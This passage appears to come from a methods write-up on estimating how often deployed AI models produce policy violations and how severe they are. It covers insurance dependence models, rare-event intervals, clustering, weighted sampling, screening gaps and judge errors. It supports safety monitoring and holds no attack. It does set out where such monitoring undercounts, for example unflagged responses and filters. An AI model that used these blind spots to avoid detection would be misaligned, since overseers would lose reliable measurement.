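Two ways of summarising a user's violations create a pattern between their number and severity even when the severity of each violation is unrelated to the number. Some reports grade a whole conversation by its worst response. If every violation independently has a 5% chance of being high-severity, a conversation with one violation has a 5% chance of a high-severity grade, and a conversation with five has a 23% chance. Averaging a user's grades causes a subtler problem, which *On Copula-based Collective Risk Models* (Oh, Ahn and Lee, 2019) describes for insurance claims. The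 average of many claims varies less than a single claim does, so the average claim size is statistically dependent on the number of claims even if the size of each claim is not. On a chart of average severity against number of violations, the most extreme averages would tend to belong to users with only one violation.

It is therefore safer to use individual violations to test whether rate and severity depend on each other. The analyst can add the user's number of violations as a predictor in the ordered logit for severity and check whether its coefficient differs from zero. The standard errors should account for similarity between violations by the same user.

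### One hidden score and a policy line

A single hidden score may determine both whether a response is a violation and how severe it is, as in the Tobit model. The response is a violation if its score is above a line set by the policy, and its severity is the distance above the line. Even in this model, a large fall in the rate does not guarantee a large fall in severity.

With a normally distributed score, it doesn't. Let the standard deviation be 1 and let the mean be d below the line. Then

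violation rate = 1 − Φ(d)

mean excess = φ(d) / [1 − Φ(d)] − d,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. If the mean is 3 below the line, 0.135% of responses are violations and they exceed the line by 0.28 on average. If further training moves the mean to 4 below the line, the rate falls about 43-fold, to 0.0032%, but the mean excess falls only to 0.23. The upper tail of a normal distribution drops so steeply that most of the scores above a distant line are only just above it. Someone who compared the two versions of the model might conclude that rate and severity had separate causes, although one score determined both.

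Whether a general improvement in scores changes conditional severity depends on the shape of the tail. With an exponential tail, the mean excess over the threshold is the same wherever the threshold is, so the improvement lowers the rate but leaves conditional severity unchanged. The earthquake formula that *ERRORQUAKE* fits to language models' errors has an exponential tail.

With a Pareto tail, severity can move in the opposite direction to the rate. Suppose the chance of a score above z is 1/z³ for any z above 1, so the mean excess over a line at z is z/2. With the line at 10, one response in 1,000 is a violation and the mean excess is 5. If training then lowers every score by 10, the rate falls to one in 8,000, but the mean excess rises to 10. The average violation is twice as bad even though every response has improved, because only responses that originally scored above 20 are still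 violations. Expected severity per response still falls by three-quarters.

A developer can also change the rate by moving the threshold for counting an output as harmful. The next table uses the normal distribution again to compare a better model with a looser policy.

| | Violations per million | Mean excess over the line | Mean score of a violation | Responses scoring above 4, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
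| Original (mean 0, line at 3) | 1,350 | 0.28 | 3.28 | 32 |
| Better model (mean −1, line at 3) | 32 | 0.23 | 3.23 | 0.3 |
| Looser policy (mean 0, line at 4) | 32 | 0.23 | 4.23 | 32 |

The better model and the looser policy have the same violation rate and the same mean excess. They differ only in the last two columns, which use a fixed scale. Under the looser policy, violations are rarer and their mean score is higher, although the model has not changed. A stricter policy would add many mild violations, raising the rate and lowering the mean score. If the policy changed between two reports, the developer should have the judge apply one version to both samples, or report the exceedance rate at a fixed level of severity.

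An analyst who has a numerical score for every response, including the permitted ones, can examine the tail by calculating the mean excess over the line at several levels. As the line rises, the mean excess falls if the tail is like a normal distribution's, stays constant if it is exponential and rises if it is Pareto. The highest levels matter most for catastrophic failures, but the estimates there are the least certain because the fewest responses exceed them. To test whether one score is enough, the analyst can compare the Tobit model with Cragg's two-equation version.

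### Filters that remove the worst cases

Many deployed models have filters that block some outputs before users see them. The filter in the earlier example stopped mostly low-severity violations, which raised the mean severity of the rest. Developers are more likely to aim a filter at the worst outputs and to use it where the risk is highest, which can reverse the apparent relation between rate and severity.

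In the earlier example with two traffic segments, the 500 violations in the riskier segment B might be 150 low, 200 medium and 150 high. If the developer installs a filter only in that segment, and it stops 15 of the low violations, 180 of the medium ones and all of the high ones, 135 low and 20 medium violations remain. The rate in segment B is now 0.155%, still more than 15 times the rate in segment A, but the mean severity has fallen from 2.0 to 1.13, slightly below segment A's 1.2. The segment with more violations used to have the more severe ones on average, and the filter has reversed that.

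These figures correctly describe what users receive, but they are misleading about what the model produces. A manager who saw only the filtered results might conclude that segment B had many trivial violations and remove the filter. Expected severity in that segment would then rise nearly sixfold, from 0.00175 to 0.01.

The developer can check whether a filter is selective in this way by keeping the blocked outputs and having the same judge grade them. In this example, the filter stopped 10% of the low-severity violations, 90% of the medium ones and all of the high ones. If the three shares had been equal, the filter would have lowered the rate without changing conditional severity. Without the blocked outputs, the developer would have to rely on a selection model and its assumptions.

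Insurance has similar gaps in its records. Under a policy with a deductible, the customer pays the first part of any loss, so the insurer may never hear about losses smaller than that amount. Shi and Zhao show that this changes both the number of claims and the distribution of their sizes. In their simulations, a model that assumed rate and severity were independent gave biased estimates of both when small losses were missing, but only of severity when the records were complete. Their correction assumes that the deductible doesn't affect the losses. The equivalent assumption may be false for an AI filter, because a user whose request is blocked can rephrase it and try again.

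Customers can also filter which claims get recorded. Under a bonus-malus system, drivers pay less after years without a claim and more after making one, so they have a reason to pay for minor damage themselves. Park, Kim and Ahn (2018), in *Does hunger for bonuses drive the dependence between claim frequency and severity?*, show that this behaviour can make claim frequency and severity dependent even when accident frequency and severity are independent. Their model accounts for two findings that had seemed contradictory, a weak positive dependence for liability claims and a moderate negative one for collision claims. It also implies that the strength of the dependence varies with a driver's current discount. A correlation in the records may therefore come partly from which cases were reported.

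### How insurers model the dependence

Insurers traditionally set the basic price of a policy by multiplying the expected number of claims by the expected size of a claim. *Bayesian CART models for aggregate claim modeling* (2024) lists three main ways to let claim count and claim size depend on each other: using the count as a predictor of size, including shared random effects in the models of both, and joining their distributions with a copula.

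Using the count as a predictor needs the least new machinery. Garrido, Genest and Schulz (2015), in *Generalized linear models for dependent frequency and severity of insurance claims*, model the mean claim size of a policyholder with N claims as μe^(θN). Each extra claim multiplies the mean size by e^θ, so θ is positive if frequent claimants have larger claims and negative if they have smaller ones. If N follows a Poisson distribution with mean ν, the expected total is the mean of Nμe^(θN), which works out as

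E[total] = νμ × exp{ν(e^θ − 1) + θ}.

The last factor corrects for dependence and equals 1 when θ is zero. The equation for the number of claims is the same as under independence, so an analyst can still fit the two parts separately.

The exponential form can predict severities outside the scale used for AI violations. If θ were 0.1, a user with 50 violations would have a predicted mean severity 134 times that of a user with one, which is impossible on a scale from 1 to 3. An ordered logit keeps its predictions within the scale. The analyst can also use the logarithm of the count as the predictor to reduce the influence of a few extreme users.

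A random effect is a hidden trait that varies from one policyholder to another. Ahn, Cheung and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal relativities in a modified Bonus-Malus system with long memory transition rules*, use a model in which every policyholder has two of these, one multiplying the expected number of claims and one multiplying their expected size. If the two multipliers each average 1, the expected total over all policyholders is

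E[total] = νμ × (1 + covariance of the two multipliers).

Suppose the rate and severity multipliers are both 0.5 for half of a model's users and both 1.5 for the other half. Their covariance is 0.25, so the expected total is 25% higher than νμ.

Random effects can separate differences between users from changes in one user's behaviour over time. Risky users may have more violations and more severe ones, while a user's busiest weeks may consist mostly of trivial violations. A model with only the count as a predictor would combine these opposite patterns in one coefficient. To separate them, the analyst needs to observe the same users over several periods, which is impossible if the developer has removed all user identifiers from the logs. The relation between rate and severity may also differ between groups. *Bayesian CART models for aggregate claim modeling* describes an analysis of German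 car insurance in which shared random effects captured dependence that varied by region.

A copula is a function that joins two separate distributions into one. It converts each quantity to a position between 0 and 1 in its own distribution, and then describes how the two positions move together:

P(N ≤ n and S ≤ s) = C(F_N(n), F_S(s)).

Here F_N and F_S are the cumulative distributions of the count and the severity, and C is the copula. If the count and severity are independent, C is the product of F_N and F_S. Dependence is strongest where both quantities are low in a Clayton copula, and where both are high in a Gumbel copula. Analysts often express the overall strength of the dependence as Kendall's τ, a rank correlation between −1 and 1.

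*Total loss estimation using copula-based regression models* (Krämer, Brechmann and colleagues, 2012) models the number of claims jointly with their average size. In one of its worked examples, the expected loss on a policy is €2,723 if the two are independent. With τ at 0.2, the expected loss is 4% to 6% higher, between €2,837 and €2,880 depending on the copula family. Shi and Zhao, and Oh and colleagues, instead model the count jointly with the size of each claim, which avoids the problem with averages.

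The models also differ in how they treat policyholders with no claims. Shi and Zhao's copula includes them, so it assumes a distribution of claim sizes even for people who never made a claim. That can make sense for a building that happened not to catch fire. But a response with no violation has no severity, so for violations it is more natural to apply a copula only to users with at least one. Krämer and colleagues use only positive claim counts, and Oh and colleagues model whether there is any claim as a separate step.

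### What insurers have found

Studies of real insurance claims have found both positive and negative dependence between rate and severity. Ignoring this dependence can cause anything from almost no error to a large error in the estimated chance of extreme losses.

| Study | Data | Dependence | Effect of assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krämer and colleagues | 7,663 groups of German car policies, 2000 | Positive, τ = 0.27 | Estimated total loss 6.6% lower |
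| Garrido and colleagues | 799,877 Canadian records of collision cover, 2003–05 | Negative, θ = −0.14 | Estimated losses about 0.1% lower on average |
| Shi and Zhao | 2,080 yearly records from a Wisconsin fund insuring public property, 2009–10 | Negative, τ = −0.19 | 99th percentile of the fund's total loss 16% lower |
| Oh and colleagues | 1,000,000 Massachusetts car policyholders, 2006 | Slightly negative, correlation −0.018 | Little change in mean losses |

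In the Canadian data, a clear dependence between the number of claims and their size had almost no effect on prices. Policyholders with one claim averaged 4,757 Canadian dollars per claim, those with two averaged 4,121 and those with three averaged 3,600. The estimate of θ implies that the mean claim size is about 13% smaller for each extra claim. This estimate is 3.6 times its standard error (the paper prints a ratio of 4.1). Yet allowing for the dependence changed the expected loss for individual records by between −1.6% and +1.4%. Only 311 of the 18,895 records with any claim had more than one, so the number of claims could matter in few cases. The correction factor alone is about 0.87, but the fitted μ rises to offset it.

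AI violations may be more concentrated than insurance claims. In the invented example above, a third of the conversations with any violation had several, and the covariance came to 9% of the total. The insurance estimates also leave out much of the association between frequency and severity, because the models already include predictors such as the driver's age, the region and the type of public body insured. An AI developer that reports only overall figures makes no such adjustment, so its error could be closer to the one-third shortfall in the example with two traffic segments.

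Garrido and colleagues also warn that correlations can be a misleading test of whether the number of claims and their average size are related. When they entered an average claim of zero for everyone who had no claims, the correlation between the two was 0.68, and the rank correlation was 0.9999. Both suggest a strong positive relation, but average claim size fell as the number of claims rose. Nearly 98% of the records were zeros, so the correlations mostly reflected that people without claims have zero for both. Among people with claims, the correlations were close to zero, but these were also uninformative because 98% of those people had exactly one claim. The same calculation on live AI traffic would be even more misleading, because violations are much rarer than car accidents.

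A likelihood-ratio test checks whether a model that allows dependence fits better than one that doesn't, by more than its extra parameters alone would explain. For the Wisconsin data, Shi and Zhao found a statistic of 70.8 for one extra parameter, where anything above 3.8 is significant at the 5% level. Choosing between families of copula requires a different test, because no family is a special case of another. Krämer and colleagues used Vuong's test, which compares how well two models fit each observation, and it favoured the Clayton copula. Their estimate of the dependence, τ, was 0.27 with the Clayton copula and 0.16 with the Gaussian.

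Dependence can matter more for extreme losses than for average ones. For the Wisconsin fund, the copula model's estimate of total loss was 5% higher than the independence model's at the 90th percentile and 19% higher at the 99th. The opposite happened in Shi and Zhao's simulations, where negative dependence made large totals less likely. The simulations kept the distribution of claim sizes fixed, whereas fitting the copula model to real data also changed the estimated distribution of sizes. An analyst therefore can't predict from the sign of the dependence alone whether the independence model will overstate or understate the worst outcomes.

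The Massachusetts results are harder to interpret. Oh and colleagues compared their model with a Tweedie model across 30 groups of drivers. The two were about equally accurate for mean losses, but for the 99.5th percentile the typical error was about $2,050 with their model and $3,120 with the Tweedie. A correlation of −0.018 seems too weak to explain this gap. Much of it may arise because a standard Tweedie regression forces both the number of claims and their average size to rise whenever the predicted loss rises.

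The sign of the dependence varies with the kind of risk. Garrido and colleagues point out that flood claims tend to be both frequent and large in badly affected neighbourhoods, while drivers who make several collision claims in a year have usually had minor accidents. Shi and Zhao suggest that one region may have frequent but modest storms and another rare but devastating ones, and that crime may follow a similar pattern. They treat the sign as an empirical question, since there are often plausible theories for both. The sign for AI violations also has to be established from data, which must come from live traffic and controlled tests.

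## Estimating both numbers from a sample of live traffic

A judge can rarely read all of a model's traffic, so developers usually estimate the rate and severity of violations from a sample. Only violations receive a severity grade, so at a violation rate of 0.01%, a sample of a million responses yields about 100 grades. If 5% of violations are high-severity, the sample contains only about five high-severity violations.

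*Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (Bai and Lam, 2023) shows that the margin of error of a rare-event rate, as a fraction of the rate, is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of events found. For a 95% interval and k events, it is roughly 1.96/√k. In the earlier sample of a million responses, the margin is about 14% for the 200 violations but 62% for the 10 high-severity ones.

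A small margin of error can still be useless for a rare event. If the rate is 10 per million, a margin of 0.01 percentage points is ten times the rate. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (McGrath and Burke, 2021) therefore recommends a margin between 10% and 50% of the expected rate. At 10 high-severity violations per million responses, a 50% margin requires about 1.5 million responses and a 10% margin about 38 million.

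The mean severity of a violation can look more certain than it is. With scores of 1, 2 and 3, the 200 grades give a mean of 1.30 with a margin of only 0.08. If high violations score 10 instead of 3, the mean is 1.65 and the margin is 0.27. The ten high violations then account for 91% of the variance in severity, so the estimate depends heavily on how many high violations the sample happened to include.

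### Intervals for small counts

The textbook 95% confidence interval for a proportion, the Wald interval, is p̂ ± 1.96√[p̂(1 − p̂)/n], where p̂ is the observed proportion and n is the number of observations. It works badly for small counts, and with three events or fewer its lower limit is below zero. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested it on simulated samples of 10 to 250 observations. With high proportions and fewer than 50 observations, the nominal 95% interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and sometimes 60% or less. For a given sample size, the interval is equally wide at 5% and 95%, so it has the same problem when few violations are severe.

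Three other intervals suit small counts better:

- The Wilson interval contains every rate from which the observed proportion is less than 1.96 standard errors away, using the standard error at that rate. For k rare events, its limits are approximately (k + 1.92 ± 1.96√(k + 0.96))/n.
- The exact interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count of k or fewer would have a 2.5% probability, and its lower limit is the rate at which a count of k or more would.
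- The Jeffreys interval runs from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point of a beta distribution with parameters k + ½ and n − k + ½.

For the 10 high-severity cases, the results are:

| 95% interval | High-severity violations per million responses | High-severity share of the 200 violations |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 3.8 to 16.2 | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| Wilson | 5.4 to 18.4 | 2.7% to 9.0% |
| Exact | 4.8 to 18.4 | 2.4% to 9.0% |
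| Jeffreys | 5.1 to 17.7 | 2.6% to 8.7% |

The last three intervals differ little, and each runs from about half the estimate to nearly twice it. Bai and Lam note that the exact interval is somewhat wide because it guarantees at least 95% coverage, which Wilson's does not. McGrath and Burke cite earlier advice to use Wilson or Jeffreys for small samples.

If a sample contains no events, the upper limit is the rate p that would produce that result 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. The two-sided exact interval gives a higher limit, about 3.7/n. Suppose the judge had a fourth grade, "catastrophic", and never used it in the million responses. The true rate of catastrophic responses could still be 3 per million, which is 3,000 a week for a service that produces a billion responses a week.

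A developer can also choose a target number of events instead of a number of responses, and sample until reaching it. Bai and Lam give intervals for this design. Finding 30 high-severity violations in the example would take about 3 million responses.

### Violations that come in clusters

These intervals assume that responses are independent. In live traffic, a user who finds a way around the rules may use it repeatedly, so 20 violations by one user contain less information about the overall rate than 20 by different users. The design effect measures the loss. It is the variance of an estimate divided by what the variance would be if the responses were independent. With m sampled responses per conversation and a correlation ρ between violations in the same conversation,

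D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The 200 violations in the example fell in 120 conversations, with one to five in each. When violations are rare, the variance of the total is approximately the sum of the squared counts per conversation:

80 × 1² + 20 × 2² + 10 × 3² + 10 × 5² = 500.

Under independence, the variance of the violation count would be 200, so the design effect D is 2.5. The analyst adjusts the Wilson interval by replacing n with the effective sample size n/D, which is 400,000 here. This widens the interval for the violation rate from 174–230 per million to 161–249 per million.

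The design effect can be much larger if the same users return. Suppose eight of the conversations with five violations each belonged to one person, and every other conversation belonged to someone different. Squaring each user's total and adding the squares gives 1,900, for a design effect of 9.5. The 200 violations then contain about as much information on the rate as 21 independent ones. An analyst without user identifiers could calculate only the earlier figure of 2.5.

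Users also differ in how much they use a model. Anglin gives a common approximation that replaces m with the average cluster size. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, uses the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes, which gives more weight to large clusters. If 900 users have 10 responses each and 100 users have 400 each, the ordinary average is 49 but Noonan's is 328. At a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1.5 with the ordinary average and 4.3 with Noonan's. For traffic with a few very heavy users, the ordinary average would make the interval much too narrow. Even Noonan's formula assumes that heavy users have the same violation rate as light ones. Summing the squared counts for each user avoids that assumption.

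Each severity level needs its own design effect. If ten different users received the ten high-severity violations, D would be 1 for high severity even though it was 9.5 for all violations. If one user received five of them, D would be 3. Noonan found a similar difference in a collection of documents, where 1,000 clustered rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimates at the median but about 621 at the 95th percentile. The correlation between raw scores can also be low when the highest scores are clustered. For a language model's scores on questions about the same paragraph, the estimated correlation was close to zero for raw scores but 0.064 for whether a score was above the 90th percentile.

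For conditional severity, the analyst can use a design effect based on ranks. *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) recommends a rank correlation because the usual correlation depends on the scores and has no clear definition for ordered grades. The analyst can also use the bootstrap, drawing users at random with replacement, keeping each user's violations together, recalculating the mean severity, and repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

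The number of users matters as well as the number of violations. In simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts each, Anglin found that this bootstrap, even after an adjustment for small samples, produced intervals containing the true proportion 91.7% of the time. Also resampling the texts within each person raised this to 94.7%. An Agresti–Coull interval, which is similar to Wilson's, also reached 94.7% after corrections for clustering and the small number of people.

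A developer can remove the clustering within conversations, and so avoid much of the problem, by reading one response from each of a million conversations instead of all ten responses from each of 100,000. Estimating the violation rate per conversation still requires reading whole conversations.

### Sampling suspicious items more often

Social platforms had to measure rare violations long before chatbot developers did. They call the share of views that go to forbidden content its prevalence. According to its *Transparency Report*, Google estimates this figure for YouTube by sampling views and sending the videos to reviewers. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026.

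A purely random sample wastes most of its labels on harmless items. Pinterest instead samples suspicious items more often and then corrects for having done so. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which has run daily for over a year:

1. A classifier gives each item j a risk score sⱼ. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median.
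2. The system calculates a sampling weight, wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε), where Cⱼ is the number of views that day. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk count. The small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection.
3. The system draws items at random. The probability of item j on each draw is πⱼ = wⱼ / Σw.
4. A language model labels each drawn item, with Y = 1 for a violation and Y = 0 otherwise. The risk score has no influence on the label.
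5. The Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimator corrects for the unequal probabilities:

p̂ = Σ(CᵢYᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(Cᵢ/πᵢ), summed over the draws.

Dividing by πᵢ makes an item with three times the usual chance of selection count a third as much. The standard error is approximately √(Σeᵢ²) divided by Σ(Cᵢ/πᵢ), where eᵢ = (Cᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − p̂). A chatbot's response usually has one reader, so a developer could set every C to 1, and the weight would then depend only on the risk score.

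In three policy areas, using the risk score raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 over sampling by views alone. Pinterest doesn't publish the rates themselves. In the example here, a random sample of 10,000 responses would contain about two violations. With a tenfold increase, a weighted sample of the same size would contain about 20, of which perhaps only one would be high-severity.

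Dobi and colleagues also tested the method on an artificial population of 300,000 items, of which about 0.5% were violations. For each setting, they drew 500 samples of 10,000 items. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the 95% interval by 46% and increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9%. Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. At γ = 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1.

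The reason is that a violation with a low risk score gets an enormous weight if it enters the sample at all. Pinterest tracks this with Kish's effective sample size:

ESS = (Σaᵢ)² / Σaᵢ², where aᵢ = Cᵢ/πᵢ.

If all the aᵢ are equal, ESS equals the number of draws. In the simulation, ESS was 43% of that number at γ = 1, 8% at γ = 2 and about 1% at γ = 4. Dobi and colleagues advise using the smallest γ that finds enough violations.

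ESS measures only how unequal the weights are, so it may not reflect other losses of precision. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores much less accurate, the interval widened by 63% while ESS rose slightly. The problem was visible instead in the share of violations in the sample, which fell from 1.9% to 0.8%. The estimate remained within 0.3% of the truth on average because the correction depends on the selection probabilities, not on the accuracy of the scores.

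### How many labels to spend on unflagged responses

Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 of the million responses in the example, and these contain 160 of the 200 violations. The developer can label 10,000 responses. With a simple random sample, the estimated number of violations has a standard error of 141. If the developer instead samples each flagged response 99 times as often as each unflagged one, half the sample comes from each group and the standard error falls to 91.

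This design usually makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The 5,000 responses drawn from the flagged group include about 80 violations, each of which represents two in the full group. In four samples out of five, the 5,000 unflagged responses contain none. The estimate is then about 160, with a 95% interval of roughly 125 to 195, which excludes the true figure of 200. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because the sample has no unflagged violations to redraw. By the rule of three, finding none in 5,000 is compatible with as many as 594 violations among the 990,000 unflagged responses.

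The most precise design is Neyman allocation, which gives each group a number of labels proportional to its size times the standard deviation of the outcome within it. Here that means about 1,700 labels for flagged responses and 8,300 for the rest, with a standard error of 75. The sample contains only about 27 violations, a third as many as in the half-and-half design, but it gives a more precise estimate of the total. If the classifier's scores were accurate probabilities of a violation, the same rule would make each response's chance of selection proportional to the square root of its score.

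Another safeguard is to take a fixed share of the draws completely at random. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this method, called defensive sampling, to estimate rare failures of language models. If a fifth of the draws are taken this way, no response can count for more than five times what it would in a simple random sample.

### Extending the estimator to severity

The same sample can provide every figure on severity. For the exceedance rate at a given level, the analyst sets Y to 1 only if the violation is at or above that level. For mean conditional severity, the analyst divides the weighted total of severity by the weighted number of violations:

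μ̂ = Σ(VᵢSᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(Vᵢ/πᵢ),

where V is 1 for a violation and S is its severity score. (If the analyst counts views, each term also includes Cᵢ.) The share of violations that are high-severity is likewise the ratio of two weighted counts. An unweighted average of the grades would describe the violations that the classifier tends to find.

A classifier trained to find any violation may mostly recognise common, mild ones. In the example, suppose it is good at spotting insults but poor at spotting dangerous technical advice. A second classifier, which looks for subjects such as weapons or hacking, picks out 20,000 of the unflagged responses:

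| | Flagged as likely violations | Unflagged, sensitive subject | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 10,000 | 20,000 | 970,000 |
| Low violations | 135 | 5 | 10 |
| Medium violations | 23 | 8 | 9 |
| High violations | 2 | 7 | 1 |

The first group contains 80% of all violations but only 20% of the high-severity ones. Its mean severity is 1.17, compared with 1.30 overall. The half-and-half design, which improved the estimate of the overall rate, makes the estimate for high severity worse than a simple random sample would. A design with three groups improves both:

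| Use of 10,000 labels | Standard error for all violations (true number 200) | Standard error for high severity (true number 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 141 | 32 |
| 5,000 flagged, 5,000 unflagged | 91 | 40 |
| 2,000 flagged, 4,000 sensitive, 4,000 others | 76 | 17 |

Even 17 is too large when the true number is 10. About 290,000 labels divided in the same proportions would match the precision of labelling all million responses as a random sample. With only 10,000 labels, none of these designs can usefully estimate the high-severity rate. The developer could combine several weeks of samples, as Dobi and colleagues suggest for rare policies.

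No single set of sampling weights is best for every quantity. *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) gives a compromise for estimating several averages at once, which is to sample each item in proportion to its ordinary frequency times the square root of the summed squared distances between the item's values and the averages. A severe violation counts towards both the overall rate and the high-severity rate, so this rule samples severe violations more heavily, relative to their frequency, than mild ones. A developer can increase this difference by giving the high-severity rate more importance in the sum. The true grades are unknown before labelling, so the developer has to use predicted grades instead.

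Dividing items into groups and using risk scores to choose items within each group can also protect against a poor classifier. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested this combined method in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. On a breast cancer dataset, it was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling, while sampling by score alone was slightly worse than random sampling. On one set of handwritten digits, however, the combined method was only 2.2 times as efficient as random sampling, while sampling by score alone was 3.4 times as efficient.

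Marsigli and Lopez de Haro gave each group labels in proportion to its size, because Neyman allocation requires variances that are unknown before labelling. Proportional allocation works poorly for rare severe violations, since the sensitive group in the example would get only 200 of the 10,000 labels. Rough variance estimates from a pilot sample or an earlier month would justify giving that group more, and the weights would keep the final estimate unbiased even if the variance estimates were wrong.

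### What a first screen misses

Two-stage screening is simpler. A classifier that needs little compute examines all the traffic, and a judge that needs more compute reads only the responses the classifier flags. Unflagged responses have no chance of being selected, so weighting cannot correct for their omission.

In the example, screening with the first classifier would find 160 of the 200 violations, so the reported rate would be 20% too low. The high-severity rate would be 80% too low, at 2 per million instead of 10, and expected severity would be 28% too low. Mean conditional severity would also be too low, whereas it was too high in the earlier example of a filter that tended to catch the worse violations.

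Losses compound when there are several screens. If each of two screens catches 90% of the violations that reach it, 81% of violations reach the judge. Improving a screen can also make the model look worse. If a screen goes from catching 80% of violations to catching 90%, the reported rate rises by 12.5% even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Such conversations need not break any policy. A small model screened the conversations, and a larger one graded the severity of those that remained. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The screen kept almost 90% of the conversations with any moderate or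 severe rating, so the uncorrected rate for moderate and severe cases combined would be about a tenth too low. The loss among severe cases alone could be larger or smaller.

Medical researchers have faced the same difficulty. *Fetal Alcohol Spectrum Disorder Prevalence Studies in School Settings* (McCarthy, Pink et al., 2026) reviewed 29 studies of a condition caused by alcohol exposure before birth. Most began by measuring children's height, weight and head size, and fully assessed only the children who met certain criteria. Assuming that none of the other children had the condition makes the estimated prevalence too low. Better studies also assessed a random sample of the children the first stage had ruled out.

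A developer can do the same with a random sample of unflagged responses, but the sample has to be large. In the example, the judge would have to read about 74,000 of the 990,000 unflagged responses to expect three violations, and about 370,000 to expect three high-severity ones. A second screen for sensitive subjects greatly reduces the work, because it picks out 20,000 responses that contain seven of the eight high-severity violations the first screen missed.

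## How judge errors distort the rate and the severity

The calculations so far have mostly treated the judge's labels as correct. When violations are rare, even a judge that is right 99.9% of the time can produce more false flags than true ones.

### The observed rate and its correction

Two numbers describe a judge that only decides whether a response is a violation. Its recall, r, is the share of true violations that it flags. Its false-positive rate, f, is the share of clean responses that it flags by mistake. If the true violation rate is p, the observed rate is

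p_obs = r × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose the true violation rate (p) is 0.1%, and the judge flags 90% of violations (r) and 0.1% of clean responses (f). In a million responses, it flags 900 of the 1,000 violations and 999 of the 999,000 clean responses. The observed rate is 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate, and just over half of the flags are false.

Dobi and colleagues use the same figures to argue that false positives matter more than missed violations when a policy is rarely broken. At 90% recall, missed violations can lower the observed rate by only a tenth, but false positives raise it by roughly f/p in relative terms, which grows without limit as the true rate p falls. With this judge, the observed rate is too high whenever the true rate is below f/(1 − r + f), or about 1%.

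Solving the equation for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

p = (p_obs − f) / (r − f).

In this example, the formula gives (0.1899% − 0.1%) / 0.899 = 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends using it for AI judges and estimating r and f from responses that people have also labelled.

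### False flags look like mild violations

Suppose the true violations have a mean severity of 1.5, the judge grades the ones it catches correctly, and it grades every false flag as low (a score of 1). The mean severity of the flagged responses is then

(900 × 1.5 + 999 × 1) / 1,899 = 1.24.

The report would make violations look 90% more common than they are and 18% milder. The reported expected severity would be 0.00235 instead of 0.0015, which is 57% too high.

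The same error can create a false relation between rate and severity. In these three topics, true violations have the same mean severity and the judge has the same recall:

| Topic | True rate | False-positive rate | Observed rate | True mean severity | Observed mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.19% | 1.5 | 1.24 |
| B | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.10% | 1.5 | 1.45 |
| C | 1% | 0.1% | 1.00% | 1.5 | 1.45 |

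An analyst comparing A with B would conclude that violations are milder where they are more common. Comparing A with C would suggest that they are more severe there. With enough data, both differences would be significant in a chi-squared test on the judge's grades.

### A confusion matrix for every level

A judge that grades severity can also confuse one level with another. A confusion matrix records how often each true level receives each grade, with "none" as one of the levels. The next table has the same million responses, with 600 low, 300 medium and 100 high violations, and a judge that sometimes picks the wrong level:

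| Judge's grade | Truly none | Truly low | Truly medium | Truly high | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 998,001 | 90 | 9 | 1 | 998,101 |
| Low | 999 | 480 | 60 | 4 | 1,543 |
| Medium | 0 | 30 | 225 | 35 | 290 |
| High | 0 | 0 | 6 | 60 | 66 |
| True total | 999,000 | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

The overall rate is still 90% too high, but the count of high-severity violations is 34% too low. The medium-severity count is nearly right only because the errors cancel. An analyst who corrected the overall rate and then scaled every severity level down by the same factor would get 35 high-severity violations, which is further from the true 100 than the uncorrected 66.

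The proper correction treats all the levels together. Let C be the matrix of probabilities, where the entry in row j and column k is the chance that the judge gives grade j to a response whose true level is k. (In the "truly high" column, these are 1%, 4%, 35% and 60%.) Then

reported totals = C × true totals, so true totals = C⁻¹ × reported totals.

With two levels, this is the Rogan–Gladen correction.

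To estimate C, people grade a subsample of responses that the judge has also graded, and the analyst divides each cell by its column total. If some responses were more likely to be selected than others, the analyst applies sampling weights first. The graders shouldn't see the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checked whether titles recommended by language models existed in a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form showed the judge's verdict and so biased the human labels towards it.

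### When the correction is unstable

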